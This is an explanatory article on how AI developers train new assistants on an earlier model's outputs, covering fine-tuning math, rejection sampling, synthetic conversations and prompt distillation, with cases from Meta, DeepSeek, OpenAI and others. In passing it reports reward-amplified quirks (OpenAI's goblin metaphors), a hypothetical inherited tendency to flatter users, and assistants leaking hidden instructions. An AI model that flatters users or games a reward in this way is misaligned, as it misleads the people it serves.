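# Seeding a new model's post-training data with its predecessor's outputs

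## How an old assistant comes to teach a new one

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. A developer builds one in two phases. The first gives the model its command of language and most of its knowledge. The second, post-training, teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of post-training is imitation, in which the model trains on example answers until it produces similar ones. People used to write these examples, but models now write most of them. A developer that already has an assistant (the predecessor) often uses it to write example answers for training its replacement (the successor).

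Training a new model on its predecessor's outputs saves a great deal of money and mostly works. But the new model then trains on the predecessor's phrasing, refusals and mistakes along with its knowledge, and developers have found old habits in new models that nobody meant to pass on.

### From base model to assistant

The first phase produces a base model. Developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large body of text. Reflection, an American AI company, used 23.8 trillion tokens for its Beam model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A base model can continue almost any text plausibly, but that doesn't make it helpful. It may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions.

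Post-training normally begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on records that each hold a prompt and an answer. The researcher Nathan Lambert illustrates the format with a deliberately silly conversation in *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training. The conversation opens with an instruction to be a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate. The user then asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, and the recorded answer is "Oh just 6."

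During SFT the model reads the instruction and the question and then has to predict the answer, token by token. It pays a penalty for every token to which it gave a low probability. The user's words usually carry no penalty, so the model learns how to answer and not how to ask. The total penalty, or loss, for one record is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

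where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the recorded answer, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next token. A token that the model thought 50% likely adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it thought 1% likely adds 4.6. Training changes the weights so that the sum shrinks.

The answer about helicopters is false and nothing like a pirate's, but SFT would still push the model towards it. The SFT objective sums one term per token without accounting for whether the token is worth copying, so it treats correct facts and pet phrases alike.

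Developers next train a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and scores the answer. Its training data consists of pairs of answers in which a person, or another AI, has picked the better one. In the usual setup, the probability that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ is $\sigma(r_a - r_b)$, where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the scores and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%.

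Reinforcement learning (RL) puts the scores to use. The model writes its own answers, known as rollouts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The textbook objective, which RL tries to make as large as possible, is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the answers that the model $\pi$ writes. The second measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, commonly the model after SFT, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. A developer who keeps the second term therefore trains the model, slightly, to retain what it learned in SFT.

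This sequence goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, but practice has changed since. In *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, an episode of his Interconnects podcast, Lambert notes that the developers who publish their methods now use little human-written demonstration data, and that reward models are no longer the main target of RL. Much of the scoring comes from programs that check mathematical answers or run tests on code. Timbers, who worked with Lambert at Ai2, adds that SFT now serves mainly as a "cold start" for RL. RL can only amplify behavior that a model already shows at least occasionally, so developers use SFT to introduce it.

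### Weights or data

A developer can make its next assistant by continuing to train the current one. The successor then starts with the predecessor's weights and any habits stored in them, whatever the new data contain. Alternatively, the developer can train a new base model, often a larger one with more recent text, and take it through post-training from the start. This model inherits none of the old weights, so the predecessor can influence it only through data. These data are mainly answers the predecessor wrote, but they also include its judgments of other answers if the developer used it to make them.

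Seeding is used when the new model starts from a new base model instead of its predecessor's weights. This also makes for a cleaner test of inheritance, because if the new model trains on its predecessor's answers and then repeats a metaphor the predecessor often used, the metaphor can't have come from the old weights. DeepSeek's R1 is an in-between case. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by RL alone and then used its outputs as starting data for R1, so R1 learned the behaviour from text, but the underlying base model stayed the same.

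Even if the new model starts fresh, a habit it shares with its predecessor doesn't prove that the SFT data passed it on. The base model may have absorbed machine-written text before post-training began. For example, Reflection used many open models to rewrite and solve material for an intermediate stage of Beam's training, spreading the work so that no single model's quirks would dominate. A developer may also reuse its scoring rules from one generation to the next, in which case the same reward can produce the same habit in both models without any inheritance. Separating these explanations requires varying the teacher while holding everything else fixed. Researchers do this in small experiments, but developers rarely do it with a flagship model.

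### The assistant that had no predecessor

At some point a developer had to make an assistant with no earlier one to copy. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues did this with only 14 fictional conversations between a person and a helpful AI, about 4,600 words in total, which two of them wrote ad hoc. The researchers placed this text before whatever a user typed, and a base model with 52 billion parameters continued it by writing the assistant's replies.

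They then trained the behaviour into the model so that it no longer needed the conversations in its prompt. They took existing text written by people, half of it ordinary pretraining data and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and trained the model without the conversations to give the same next-word probabilities as the model with them. They called this 2021 method context distillation. It is an ancestor of the prompt distillation that developers now use, in which a prompted model writes dialogues to serve as training data.

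InstructGPT followed a few months later, trained on demonstrations by hired writers. After that, each developer with a working assistant could use its outputs to train the next one. By 2024 Apple was replacing human demonstrations with model answers in some domains, and Meta was running six rounds of post-training on Llama 3, using the best models from one round to produce data for the next.

### Why developers reuse old answers

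Cost is the obvious reason. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert estimates that a human judgment about which of two answers is better costs from $1 to more than $10, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. Writing an answer takes a person much longer than choosing between two. In 2024 Interconnects put Meta's spending on human preference data for its latest Llama models at $10 million to $20 million or more, a figure that rests partly on rumour.

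Some training datasets are too large for people to write at any price. By Lambert's count, the reasoning data for supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in late 2025, came to about 20 billion tokens, or roughly 15 billion words. People writing a thousand words an hour would need 15 million hours to produce that much.

Training on an older model's answers helps only if those answers are good, and at first they were not. Lambert considers Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo too unreliable to have written or supervised training data, and dates the change to GPT-4. Lambert also says that models now write better answers at scale than most human writers do. People still have to supply examples for unfamiliar kinds of work, such as the professional tasks in healthcare and law that Lambert names.

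Developers use model-written answers for their cost and quality, but they have other reasons to take those answers from their own previous model. Ai2 took most of Olmo 3's SFT answers from Qwen and DeepSeek, open models by other developers. A company at the frontier has fewer options. There may be no stronger model to use, leading companies' terms forbid using their outputs to train rivals, and outsiders can no longer see closed models' full reasoning. The company can read all of its own previous model's reasoning and sample as many answers as it can afford.

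Some training examples can only come from an earlier version of the same model. Reflection wanted Beam to admit when it didn't know a fact, but no human writer or outside model could say which facts Beam didn't know. The starting model hardly ever abstained, so RL had almost no abstentions to reinforce. Reflection therefore used an earlier checkpoint of Beam (a saved version from the same development effort, not a previous release) that had already been trained with RL to abstain. Its engineers sampled 16 answers per question at each of six levels of reasoning effort. They took abstentions from questions on which the checkpoint mostly abstained and was never right, and correct answers from questions on which it was mostly right and never wrong. The resulting set was about two thirds abstentions and one third correct answers, and made up less than 1% of the SFT records for the part of post-training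 that shaped Beam's conduct.

Developers also have reason to want a new model to resemble the old one, because customers build products around the way an assistant behaves and complain when it changes. This motive is plausible but hard to document, since published recipes focus on quality and cost. There is some evidence for a related technical motive. Many developers now train several specialist models and merge them into one, and Nvidia found that specialists with very different training histories merged poorly. Its researchers suspect that models trained on different SFT data come to reason differently, which makes one a worse teacher for another. If so, training the specialists on data from the same predecessor would make merging easier.

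### What comes along with the answers

The case for expecting habits to travel starts with the loss itself. Let $q$ be the predecessor's probability distribution over answers and $p$ the successor's. The SFT loss, averaged over many answers sampled from the predecessor, is the cross-entropy $H(q,p)$, and as Lambert derives, it splits in two:

$$H(q,p) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first part depends only on the predecessor, which is fixed, so training can lower the loss only by shrinking the second part, the distance between the two models' distributions. That distance reaches zero only when the successor gives every answer with the same probability as the predecessor. The penalty becomes very large wherever the predecessor writes something to which the successor assigns almost no probability. If the predecessor opens one answer in twenty with the same compliment, the successor's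 loss is lowest when it also does so one time in twenty. Developers seldom train on raw samples, however. They usually select from them first, and $q$ then describes the distribution of the selected samples.

Real training stops well short of that minimum, so how much a student picks up from its teacher has to be measured. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained students on different teachers' answers to identical prompts. The students took on their teachers' style of reasoning, including roughly how long they reasoned before answering. But the strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, which scored 27.0 on the paper's benchmark, produced the weakest student, at 19.7, while a middling teacher produced the best one, at 22.8. Kimi-K3's student had learned to reason at length without getting the benefit. Choosing a teacher by the quality of its answers alone can therefore lead to a worse student.

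Students also pick up their teachers' sentence structure. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026), researchers trained eight small models on answers from different teachers and found each teacher's characteristic sentence patterns in its own students. The patterns remained after the researchers removed formatting markers that the students might have copied. In other experiments, a trait passed from teacher to student through strings of numbers that contain no reference to it, though *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes that effect to one fine-tuning method that uses little compute.

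The students in these studies are research models trained on the outputs of other developers' models or of small models. The plainest admission about a commercial line of models is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). OpenAI's models had begun mentioning goblins in their metaphors, and a search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing the word. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward that favoured such metaphors, and described a loop in which rewarded answers became SFT data and made the next round of training worse. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the case doesn't show how much of the habit in that model came from the data and how much from the reward.

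Goblins are harmless, but the same mechanism would carry a factual error or a tendency to flatter. Lambert relays a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy with little bias, while synthetic preference data is biased with little noise. Human annotators have different bad habits, which partly cancel out, whereas a single predecessor repeats the same ones across the whole dataset.

An older fear is that models trained on other models' outputs will narrow with each generation, losing rare facts and styles first. Lambert calls this fear outdated, because developers avoid the problem by mixing in human data, using diverse teachers, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. That seems right for the industry as a whole, but it is less reassuring for a chain of assistants that each learned mainly from the one before, because such a chain has few diverse teachers.

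How much this matters depends first on what the new model inherits. A shared turn of phrase is a nuisance, but an inherited readiness to agree with the user would be a fault in every later model. The effect also depends on whether later training removes what SFT put in. Reflection found that Beam's behaviour after SFT predicted its behaviour after RL, but that RL could dramatically change how often a habit appeared, depending on whether the reward favoured it. Habits that the reward neither favoured nor punished stayed about as common as SFT had left them. Finally, it matters whether a developer can filter the habit out of the data. OpenAI could search for "goblin" once it knew to look for that word, but a developer can't find flattery, or a trait that leaves no visible mark in the text, by searching for a word.

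## Drawing many answers and keeping the best

A developer that uses its old assistant to write training examples usually draws several answers to each prompt, scores them and trains the new model on the best ones. This is called rejection sampling. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ranks it among the most widely used and least documented methods in its area, and notes that it has no standard version. Selection improves the data, but it also changes how often each of the predecessor's habits appears in them. For a single round of selection, that change is easy to calculate.

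### The procedure

In statistics, rejection sampling is a way of sampling from a distribution that is hard to draw from directly. Statisticians draw from an easier distribution and discard whatever fails a check. In post-training, the easier distribution is the earlier model's answers, and the developer wants to sample only good ones.

The developer starts by choosing prompts. Reusing the prompts from an earlier round of SFT takes the least work, but it can cause overfitting, in which a model memorises particular examples and learns less of the general skill. The earlier model then writes N answers to each prompt, picking each token at random according to its probabilities so that the answers differ. A scorer rates every answer, and the developer keeps the best ones and runs ordinary SFT on them. In the textbook version, this SFT trains the model that wrote the answers, but a developer seeding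 a successor trains the new model instead.

There is more than one way to pick the best. Lambert works through an example with five prompts and four answers to each, which a reward model has scored as follows:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
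| Prompt 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Keeping the top answer to each prompt gives an average score of 0.76. Keeping the five highest scores in the whole table gives 0.78, but the result has two answers to prompt 3 and none to prompt 5. Selecting across the whole table therefore skews the data toward prompts the predecessor already handles well. According to Interconnects, Apple kept the best answer to each prompt when it trained its 2024 models so that no prompt dropped out, and it drew the candidates from many models.

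Developers who repeat the procedure also have to decide which weights to start from in each round. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) contrasts the usual practice of continuing to train the current model with STaR, an older method that returns to the original pretrained model every round. With STaR, only the data carry over between rounds, as when a new model is seeded with its predecessor's outputs. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a similar approach. Its developers trained a preliminary assistant to find the decisions where failed attempts at agent tasks had gone wrong, built corrected examples around those decisions, and then trained the final model from the pretrained checkpoint.

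### More answers, and more varied ones

Drawing more answers helps because a model that usually fails on a prompt may sometimes succeed. If it answers correctly with probability $s$, the chance of at least one correct answer among N is $1-(1-s)^N$. If the model gets a prompt right 5% of the time, this chance is 40% with ten answers and 79% with thirty. If the predecessor never answers a prompt correctly, $s$ is zero and the chance stays at zero however many answers the developer draws.

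This limit is easy to run into. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) sampled eight answers per prompt from a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had already been fine-tuned. Only 32% of the prompts yielded an acceptable answer, which left 1,940 training examples. These contained only answers the model could already produce, and training it further on them changed its test score from 0.225 to 0.223, a difference well within the noise. This was a small model training on its own answers to a narrow task, and a stronger successor might have gained more from the same examples.

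Training a model on its own best answers limits it to behaviour it can already reach, which can be an advantage. *ActICL* (2026) chose each model's examples from that model's own rollouts for this reason. A successor built on a different base model has no such guarantee, because its predecessor's best answers may be unlike anything it would write.

Prompts that the predecessor always fails tend to drop out of the data. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), a recipe for models that control robots and similar systems, excludes them deliberately. It sorts prompts by how many of the sampled answers are right, keeps those with mixed results and some of the easy ones, and drops those with no correct answer, partly to keep wrong attempts out of the data. DeepSeek applied a similar rule to the synthetic agent tasks it used to train V3.2 with RL, keeping only those that the model solved at least once in 100 tries.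 Such rules make sense for training, but they make the successor's practice problems depend on what its predecessor could solve.

Temperature, $T$, controls how varied the answers are. It divides the model's raw token scores before they become probabilities, which raises the odds between any two tokens to the power $1/T$. If the odds are 9 to 1 at temperature 1, they are 81 to 1 at 0.5 and 3 to 1 at 2. Higher temperatures give the scorer more varied answers to choose from, but also more bad ones. *Llama 2* (2023) found that, with 10 to 100 answers drawn from a chat model that had been through RL, the best answer scored highest at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3. For Llama 3's answers in languages other than English, Meta chose 0.6, because higher temperatures gave livelier text that sometimes switched language for no reason.

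Temperature also changes how common a habit is before anyone scores the answers. Suppose a single choice between two tokens determines whether the predecessor opens with a compliment, and it does so in 2% of answers at temperature 1. The share falls to about 0.15% at 0.6 and rises to nearly 5% at 1.3. If the share is 80% at temperature 1, it rises to 91% at 0.6 and falls to 74% at 1.3. Sampling at a low temperature therefore nearly eliminates rare habits and makes common ones more common.

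### What the scorer looks at

For mathematics and code, the scorer can be a program that passes or fails each answer, and the developer keeps those that pass. A program can't check essays or advice this way, so developers score them with a reward model or have a language model judge them against a set of criteria.

These scorers often disagree, as Meta's researchers found when they rated answers for Llama 3's training data with both a reward model and a Llama 3 checkpoint. They got the best results by keeping an answer if either one rated it highly, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Filtering too strictly can also hurt performance. For coding answers, earlier versions of Llama 3 gave one point for correctness and one for style, and the researchers at first kept only answers with both. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the rule removed too many hard prompts. To fix this,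 the researchers revised answers to the hardest prompts until the answers passed.

Lambert suggests checking any scorer by training one model on the answers it selects and another on answers picked at random from the same pool. If the first model does no better, either the scorer can't separate good answers from bad or the pool has too little to choose from. Drawing more answers is worth the money only when the scorer can separate good from bad.

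Developers differ in how much they rely on selection. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, used every sampled attempt, right or wrong, for the main part of SFT. It then repeated only the correct attempts in the closing phase, when each example changes the weights less. Most of the examples came from other developers' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3.

### What one round does to a habit

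Suppose a share $p$ of the predecessor's answers carries some habit, such as the opening compliment. The developer draws two answers per prompt and keeps the one with the higher score. With probability $p^2$ both answers carry the habit, so the kept one does too. With probability $2p(1-p)$ exactly one of them carries it, and that answer wins with probability $w$. The share of kept answers with the habit is therefore

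$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)w = p + p(1-p)(2w-1)$$

If the scorer ignores compliments, $w = 0.5$ and the share doesn't change. If $p$ is 2% and $w$ is 0.6, the share rises to about 2.4%. Even a scorer that always picked the compliment would raise it to just under 4%, because most pairs contain no compliment. Common habits gain more in absolute terms. At $p$ = 50%, a $w$ of 0.6 adds five percentage points. The formula also applies to the improvement developers want. If 30% of answers are correct and the scorer picks a correct answer over a wrong one 90% of the time, 47% of the kept answers are correct.

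With more than two answers per prompt, the useful case is a rare habit, where hardly any prompt gets more than one answer that carries it. The chance that one of the N answers does is about $Np$. That answer then has to beat the $N-1$ ordinary ones, and if it does so with probability $w_N$,

$$p' \approx N w_N \, p$$

Drawing N answers per prompt gives a habit N times as many chances to appear, but an answer with no advantage wins only one time in N, so the habit stays as common as before. If an answer with a compliment beats nine ordinary ones 15% of the time instead of 10%, compliments become 50% more common. A slight preference matters more as N grows, because the winner comes from the very top of the range of scores, where a small bonus decides more contests. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and a compliment adds just enough to win 60% of pairs. If 2% of answers contain a compliment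 before selection, the share among winners is 2.4% with two answers per prompt, roughly 3.5% with 16, and about 3.9% with 30.

Pass/fail tests work differently. If answers with the habit pass at rate $a$ and the others at rate $b$, the share among passing answers is

$$p' = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

A compliment doesn't affect whether a proof is right, so $a = b$ and the share doesn't change. A habit that helps, such as checking one's work, does become more common. If it raises the pass rate from 50% to 60%, its share rises from 2% to 2.4%. Drawing more answers doesn't change these shares unless the developer also ranks the ones that pass. Filtering with a test therefore leaves a verbal tic about as common as before, while a reward model that scores answers with the tic slightly higher can nearly double the tic's share in one round.

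The predecessor sometimes also judges the answers, as earlier versions of Llama 3 did for code. If it scores answers in its own style higher, $w$ exceeds one half for all of its habits.

These formulas use the same $p$ for every prompt, but how often a real habit appears depends on the kind of prompt. A metaphor may be common in essays and absent from code, so the calculation has to be done separately for each kind. The formulas also cover only one round. Developers often repeat the procedure, and a later section follows a habit through several rounds.

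### Repeated rounds at Meta

In each round of Llama 3's post-training, Meta's researchers drew 10 to 30 answers to every prompt collected during human annotation and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The answers usually came from the previous round's best checkpoint, or from the one best at a particular skill. In later rounds the researchers added instructions about tone and format while sampling. For Llama 2 they had sampled only from the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller ones on the answers selected from it. The "predecessor" here is an earlier stage of the same project, not a product that customers had used, but its habits could pass to the new model in the same way.

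In the early rounds, Meta's researchers found too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies in their data. A reward model had chosen many of those answers, so selection had failed to remove these habits and may have favoured them. Meta doesn't report how common they were before and after selection, which would show whether it did. The researchers wrote rules to delete or alter such examples, and limited the proportion that contained phrases like "I'm sorry".

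Meta also tested whether a model improves by training on its own answers without a good scorer. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 improved when they trained on coding answers from a larger model. The 405-billion-parameter version, which had no larger model to learn from, gained nothing from its own answers and sometimes got worse. The researchers then added checks from outside the model to show which answers worked, information that more of its own answers couldn't provide. They ran each program through a parser and a linter (a tool that flags likely errors), tested it on unit tests that the model had written, and sent failures back for correction. About a fifth of the solutions were wrong at first and right after revision. This process produced about a million coding dialogues, and only those that passed every check were used for SFT.

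### One release writing for the next

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the clearest public case of one released assistant seeding another. DeepSeek trained a new base model with 671 billion parameters, nearly three times the size of its predecessor V2.5, and fine-tuned it on 1.5 million examples. V2.5 wrote the answers for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and human annotators checked them for accuracy. Checking for accuracy doesn't remove stock phrases or favourite metaphors, so V3 could have learned V2.5's style from these answers. DeepSeek didn't measure how much of that style carried over. V3 could also have learned an assistant's style during pretraining, since DeepSeek later acknowledged that some of the web pages it used contained many answers by OpenAI's models.

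The examples for mathematics, code and logic came indirectly from an internal version of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. R1's answers were accurate but long, badly formatted and prone to overthinking. To keep V3 from learning these habits, DeepSeek trained an expert model for each domain on two versions of every example: the problem with its original answer, and the problem with R1's answer and an added instruction to reflect and verify. During RL, the expert sampled at high temperature and learned to blend the two styles without the instruction. After hundreds of RL steps, DeepSeek drew answers from the expert and used rejection sampling to keep those that were correct and concise.

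DeepSeek tested this data on V2.5, comparing it with training on short reasoning. The score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 74.6 to 83.2, and the average answer grew from 769 tokens to 1,510. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the score rose from 31.1 to 37.4, with only slightly longer answers. The mathematical answers nearly doubled in length even though the pipeline was designed to keep R1's accuracy and lose its length. Some of the extra length probably helped the model answer correctly, which makes it hard to select against, because a scorer that rewards correct answers will favour long ones wherever length helps.

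DeepSeek in turn trained the released version of R1 partly on data from V3. R1's main SFT set had about 800,000 examples, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. About 600,000 of these were reasoning examples that DeepSeek drew from an intermediate checkpoint of R1, keeping only correct answers. If a rule couldn't check an answer, V3 compared it with a reference solution. DeepSeek also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.

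DeepSeek followed V3's pipeline and reused parts of V3's SFT data for the other 200,000 or so examples, which included writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. V2.5 had written the creative writing in V3's data, so R1 very likely trained on some text from a model two releases back. Old answers can skip a generation in this way because developers can reuse a dataset after replacing the model that wrote it. The general examples made up 22% of R1's set by number and only about 6% by length, but they covered most of what people would recognise as the assistant's personality.

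### Specialists as data writers

DeepSeek has since replaced the older release that wrote the answers with temporary models. For V3.2, it trained a specialist for each of six domains, including mathematics, programming and search, and covered writing and general questions in the same framework (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025). The specialists started from the same base checkpoint as the final model, went through large-scale RL, and then wrote the final model's training data. Models trained on this data scored only slightly below the specialists, and further RL closed the gap.

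*MintAct* (2026) describes a similar scheme, including how attempts were selected, for a model that operates phones, computers and websites. One RL-trained specialist per domain attempted that domain's tasks, and a judge model kept the successful attempts. One attempt per task was enough for phones, desktops and the web, where the judge kept about 37,800, 21,000 and 7,000 attempts respectively. For tasks that involved working with images through tools, the researchers needed four attempts per task to collect enough successes, and kept about 24,000.

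Specialists are closer to siblings of the final model than to predecessors, but they may still pass on older habits. DeepSeek fine-tunes each specialist before RL and doesn't say who or what wrote the data. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) leaves this open too. For V4, DeepSeek again used specialists and merged more than ten of them into one model by training it to match their token probabilities, a form of distillation that the next section explains. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of the model's post-training gains to better synthetic data and training environments, again without naming the model that wrote the SFT answers. It also describes how employees and partners use DeepSeek's latest model in their daily work and send back their sessions, and how DeepSeek turns the failures into new training tasks. The earlier model therefore influences what its successor practises, whoever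 writes the answers.

The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes how Upstage, a Korean company, trained the 102-billion-parameter Solar Open from scratch, partly on text from its previous model, Solar Pro 2. Solar Pro 2 and several open models wrote solutions to hard problems, with two to five different approaches to each. These solutions made up about half of an 850-billion-token set of reasoning text used to train Solar Open before post-training. Solar Pro 2 also wrote questions for SFT. Its first questions were mostly trivial, so Upstage repeatedly retrained it to write harder ones, using a classifier that estimated difficulty from how much several models' answers diverged.

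Upstage added successful attempts from preliminary RL runs to its SFT answers. It describes this as a feedback loop in which RL finds a solution that works, SFT teaches it to the next version, and RL starts again from a better position. Success is the only filter Upstage mentions for these attempts, so by the pass/fail formula, any habit that didn't affect success would have been as common in the selected attempts as in the RL runs overall.

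Solar Open is a favourable case for tracing inheritance because its base model was new and Upstage names the older model, Solar Pro 2. But Solar Pro 2 was one of several sources, and much of its text was used before post-training. If the two models share a behaviour, the published recipe isn't enough to determine which training stage introduced it.

### What closed laboratories disclose

All of these recipes come from developers that release their models' weights. No comparable recipe is public for the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In its 2024 survey of post-training, Interconnects reported only rumours about two of these companies. OpenAI was said to be training its next generation of models on 50 trillion tokens of largely synthetic text, and Anthropic was said to have a synthetic corpus as large as a pretraining set. Neither rumour covers how many answers a company draws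 per prompt or what it uses to score them.

OpenAI's account of its goblin problem is a partial exception. It describes a loop of selection with $w$ above one half, followed by training on the winners. But OpenAI didn't publish the share of answers that mentioned goblins before and after selection, so outsiders can't work out how much a single round added.

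## Dialogues written by the earlier model, and direct distillation

People ask assistants follow-up questions, change their minds and expect an instruction from ten messages ago to hold. Developers therefore need whole conversations as training examples, and models now write many of them, including the user's turns. A developer that has its old model's weights can also train the new model on the probabilities the old one gives to each token.

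### Making a conversation

A synthetic conversation starts from a seed, often a message that a real person sent to a chatbot. The assistant model answers it, a second model playing the user replies, and the exchange continues until a rule stops it. Programs or judge models then check the transcript.

For Beam's open-ended conversations, Reflection took opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of real users' queries, and filtered them heavily. Many follow the same template, so it kept at most three identical prompts from each cluster of similar conversations. A simulated user wrote the follow-ups, and the conversations ran from 1 to 32 turns. Reflection cut each one at the first reply that repeated an earlier reply word for word, or at the first follow-up that a judge considered unnecessary. It then removed conversations in which the assistant had leaked its hidden instructions,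 written in a language other than English, or guessed at an answer that needed live data or a tool it didn't have.

Nvidia used a simpler stopping rule. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes about 700,000 conversations between two copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The copy playing the user could end the conversation at any point, which was meant to prevent repetitive exchanges.

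Long conversations also give a habit more chances to appear. If replies were independent, a habit found in 5% of them would appear at least once in 81% of conversations with 32 replies. In practice they aren't independent, because the model generates each reply with its earlier ones in context and may copy from them, so a single training record can contain the same habit several times.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* doesn't name the model that wrote the assistant's side of these conversations, but it says Reflection often took SFT answers from Beam's older checkpoints. Reflection trained two experts from the same starting weights and merged them at the end. The agentic expert specialised in work such as coding and search, and the alignment expert in conversation, accuracy and safety. An earlier version of Beam wrote the agentic expert's SFT examples, which Reflection filtered for correctness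 and quality. Examples shared with that expert made up 58% of the alignment expert's SFT records, and the open-ended conversations made up 15%. An unnamed open-weight model wrote the answers to questions about long documents.

The earlier model also has habits when it writes the user's messages. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude correct several of them in its synthetic prompts. The simulated users introduced themselves by name, and their messages were longer, tidier and fuller of background than most people's. SFT usually computes no loss on the user's messages, so the new model doesn't learn to write like this, but it gets most of its practice replying to users who do.

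Beam showed how such practice can spread. In some of its tasks, the simulated user withheld information that the assistant had to ask for. After training on these tasks, the alignment expert also asked needless questions in ordinary conversations, and Reflection had to add penalties to the reward to reduce them.

### Answers that only the same model can supply

Beam's clearest case of seeding from an older checkpoint is the set of examples that taught it to admit ignorance. Any good model could write the assistant's part in most conversations, but not in these. Reflection generated factual questions from documents in the pretraining data, such as which north Texas newspaperman is credited with inventing "Two-Alarm Chili" (Wick Fowler). The older checkpoint answered each question 96 times. Reflection kept at most one answer per question, and about two thirds of those it kept were abstentions.

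If an outside model had written these answers, they would reflect the limits of its knowledge instead of Beam's. A stronger model might have learned about Fowler and given the name. If Beam had never learned that fact, training on the answer would teach it to produce confident names without any basis. A weaker model's answers would teach Beam to abstain on facts it had learned.

For the same reason, a developer cannot reuse such a set for every later model. An older checkpoint of Beam had learned roughly the same facts as the new one. A successor built on a new base model, with more recent and more varied pretraining text, would have learned different facts, and training it on its predecessor's abstentions would teach it to decline questions it could answer. The developer would need to sample the new model and rebuild the set.

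The SFT set only introduced the behaviour, and much of the later improvement came from RL. Reflection's reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. Among the test questions on which the model abstained at low reasoning effort, the share it answered wrongly at high effort fell from 41% before RL to 12% after.

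### Training without the instruction

In prompt distillation, a developer gives the old model an instruction that changes its default manner, collects the answers, and trains the new model on them with the instruction removed.

Take the instruction "Answer in one sentence and use metric units." A user asks how hot an oven should be for bread, and the predecessor answers, "About 230 °C for most plain loaves." The training record contains the question and the answer only. After thousands of such records, the successor gives short, metric answers without being told to. In symbols, the predecessor $q$ writes an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ with the instruction $c$ in view, and the successor learns to write it from $x$ alone:

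$$y \sim q(\cdot \mid c, x), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The loss doesn't distinguish between words the instruction caused and words the predecessor would have written anyway. If the predecessor tends to qualify every answer with "for most", the successor learns that as well.

Answers can also refer to an instruction that the successor will never see, as in "Since you asked for one sentence", which is one reason to filter out leaked instructions. Reflection took an extra step with Beam's safety examples. A model with the safety policy in its prompt wrote several answers with reasoning, and a judge removed those that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. A separate model then rewrote the reasoning to read as general thinking about safety rather than a recital of the policy. Beam trained on the result without the policy in its prompt.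 The rewriting model's habits can also enter the data.

### Giving a model a character

Developers use the same technique to shape an assistant's personality. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published their full methods, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built an open version in *Open Character Training* and tried it on three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including a humorous, a loving and a malicious one. The humorous persona, for instance, is "not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

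A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts with these statements in its context, and the small model answered the same prompts without them. The researchers then trained the small model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. GLM's answer was always the preferred one, so the training also favours GLM's writing wherever it regularly differs from the small model's, even in ways unrelated to the persona. The study didn't test this side effect.

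In the next stage, the newly trained small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself, and the researchers then used SFT to train it on this text. Some of the text included details that were not in the statements. For example, a relaxed version of Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

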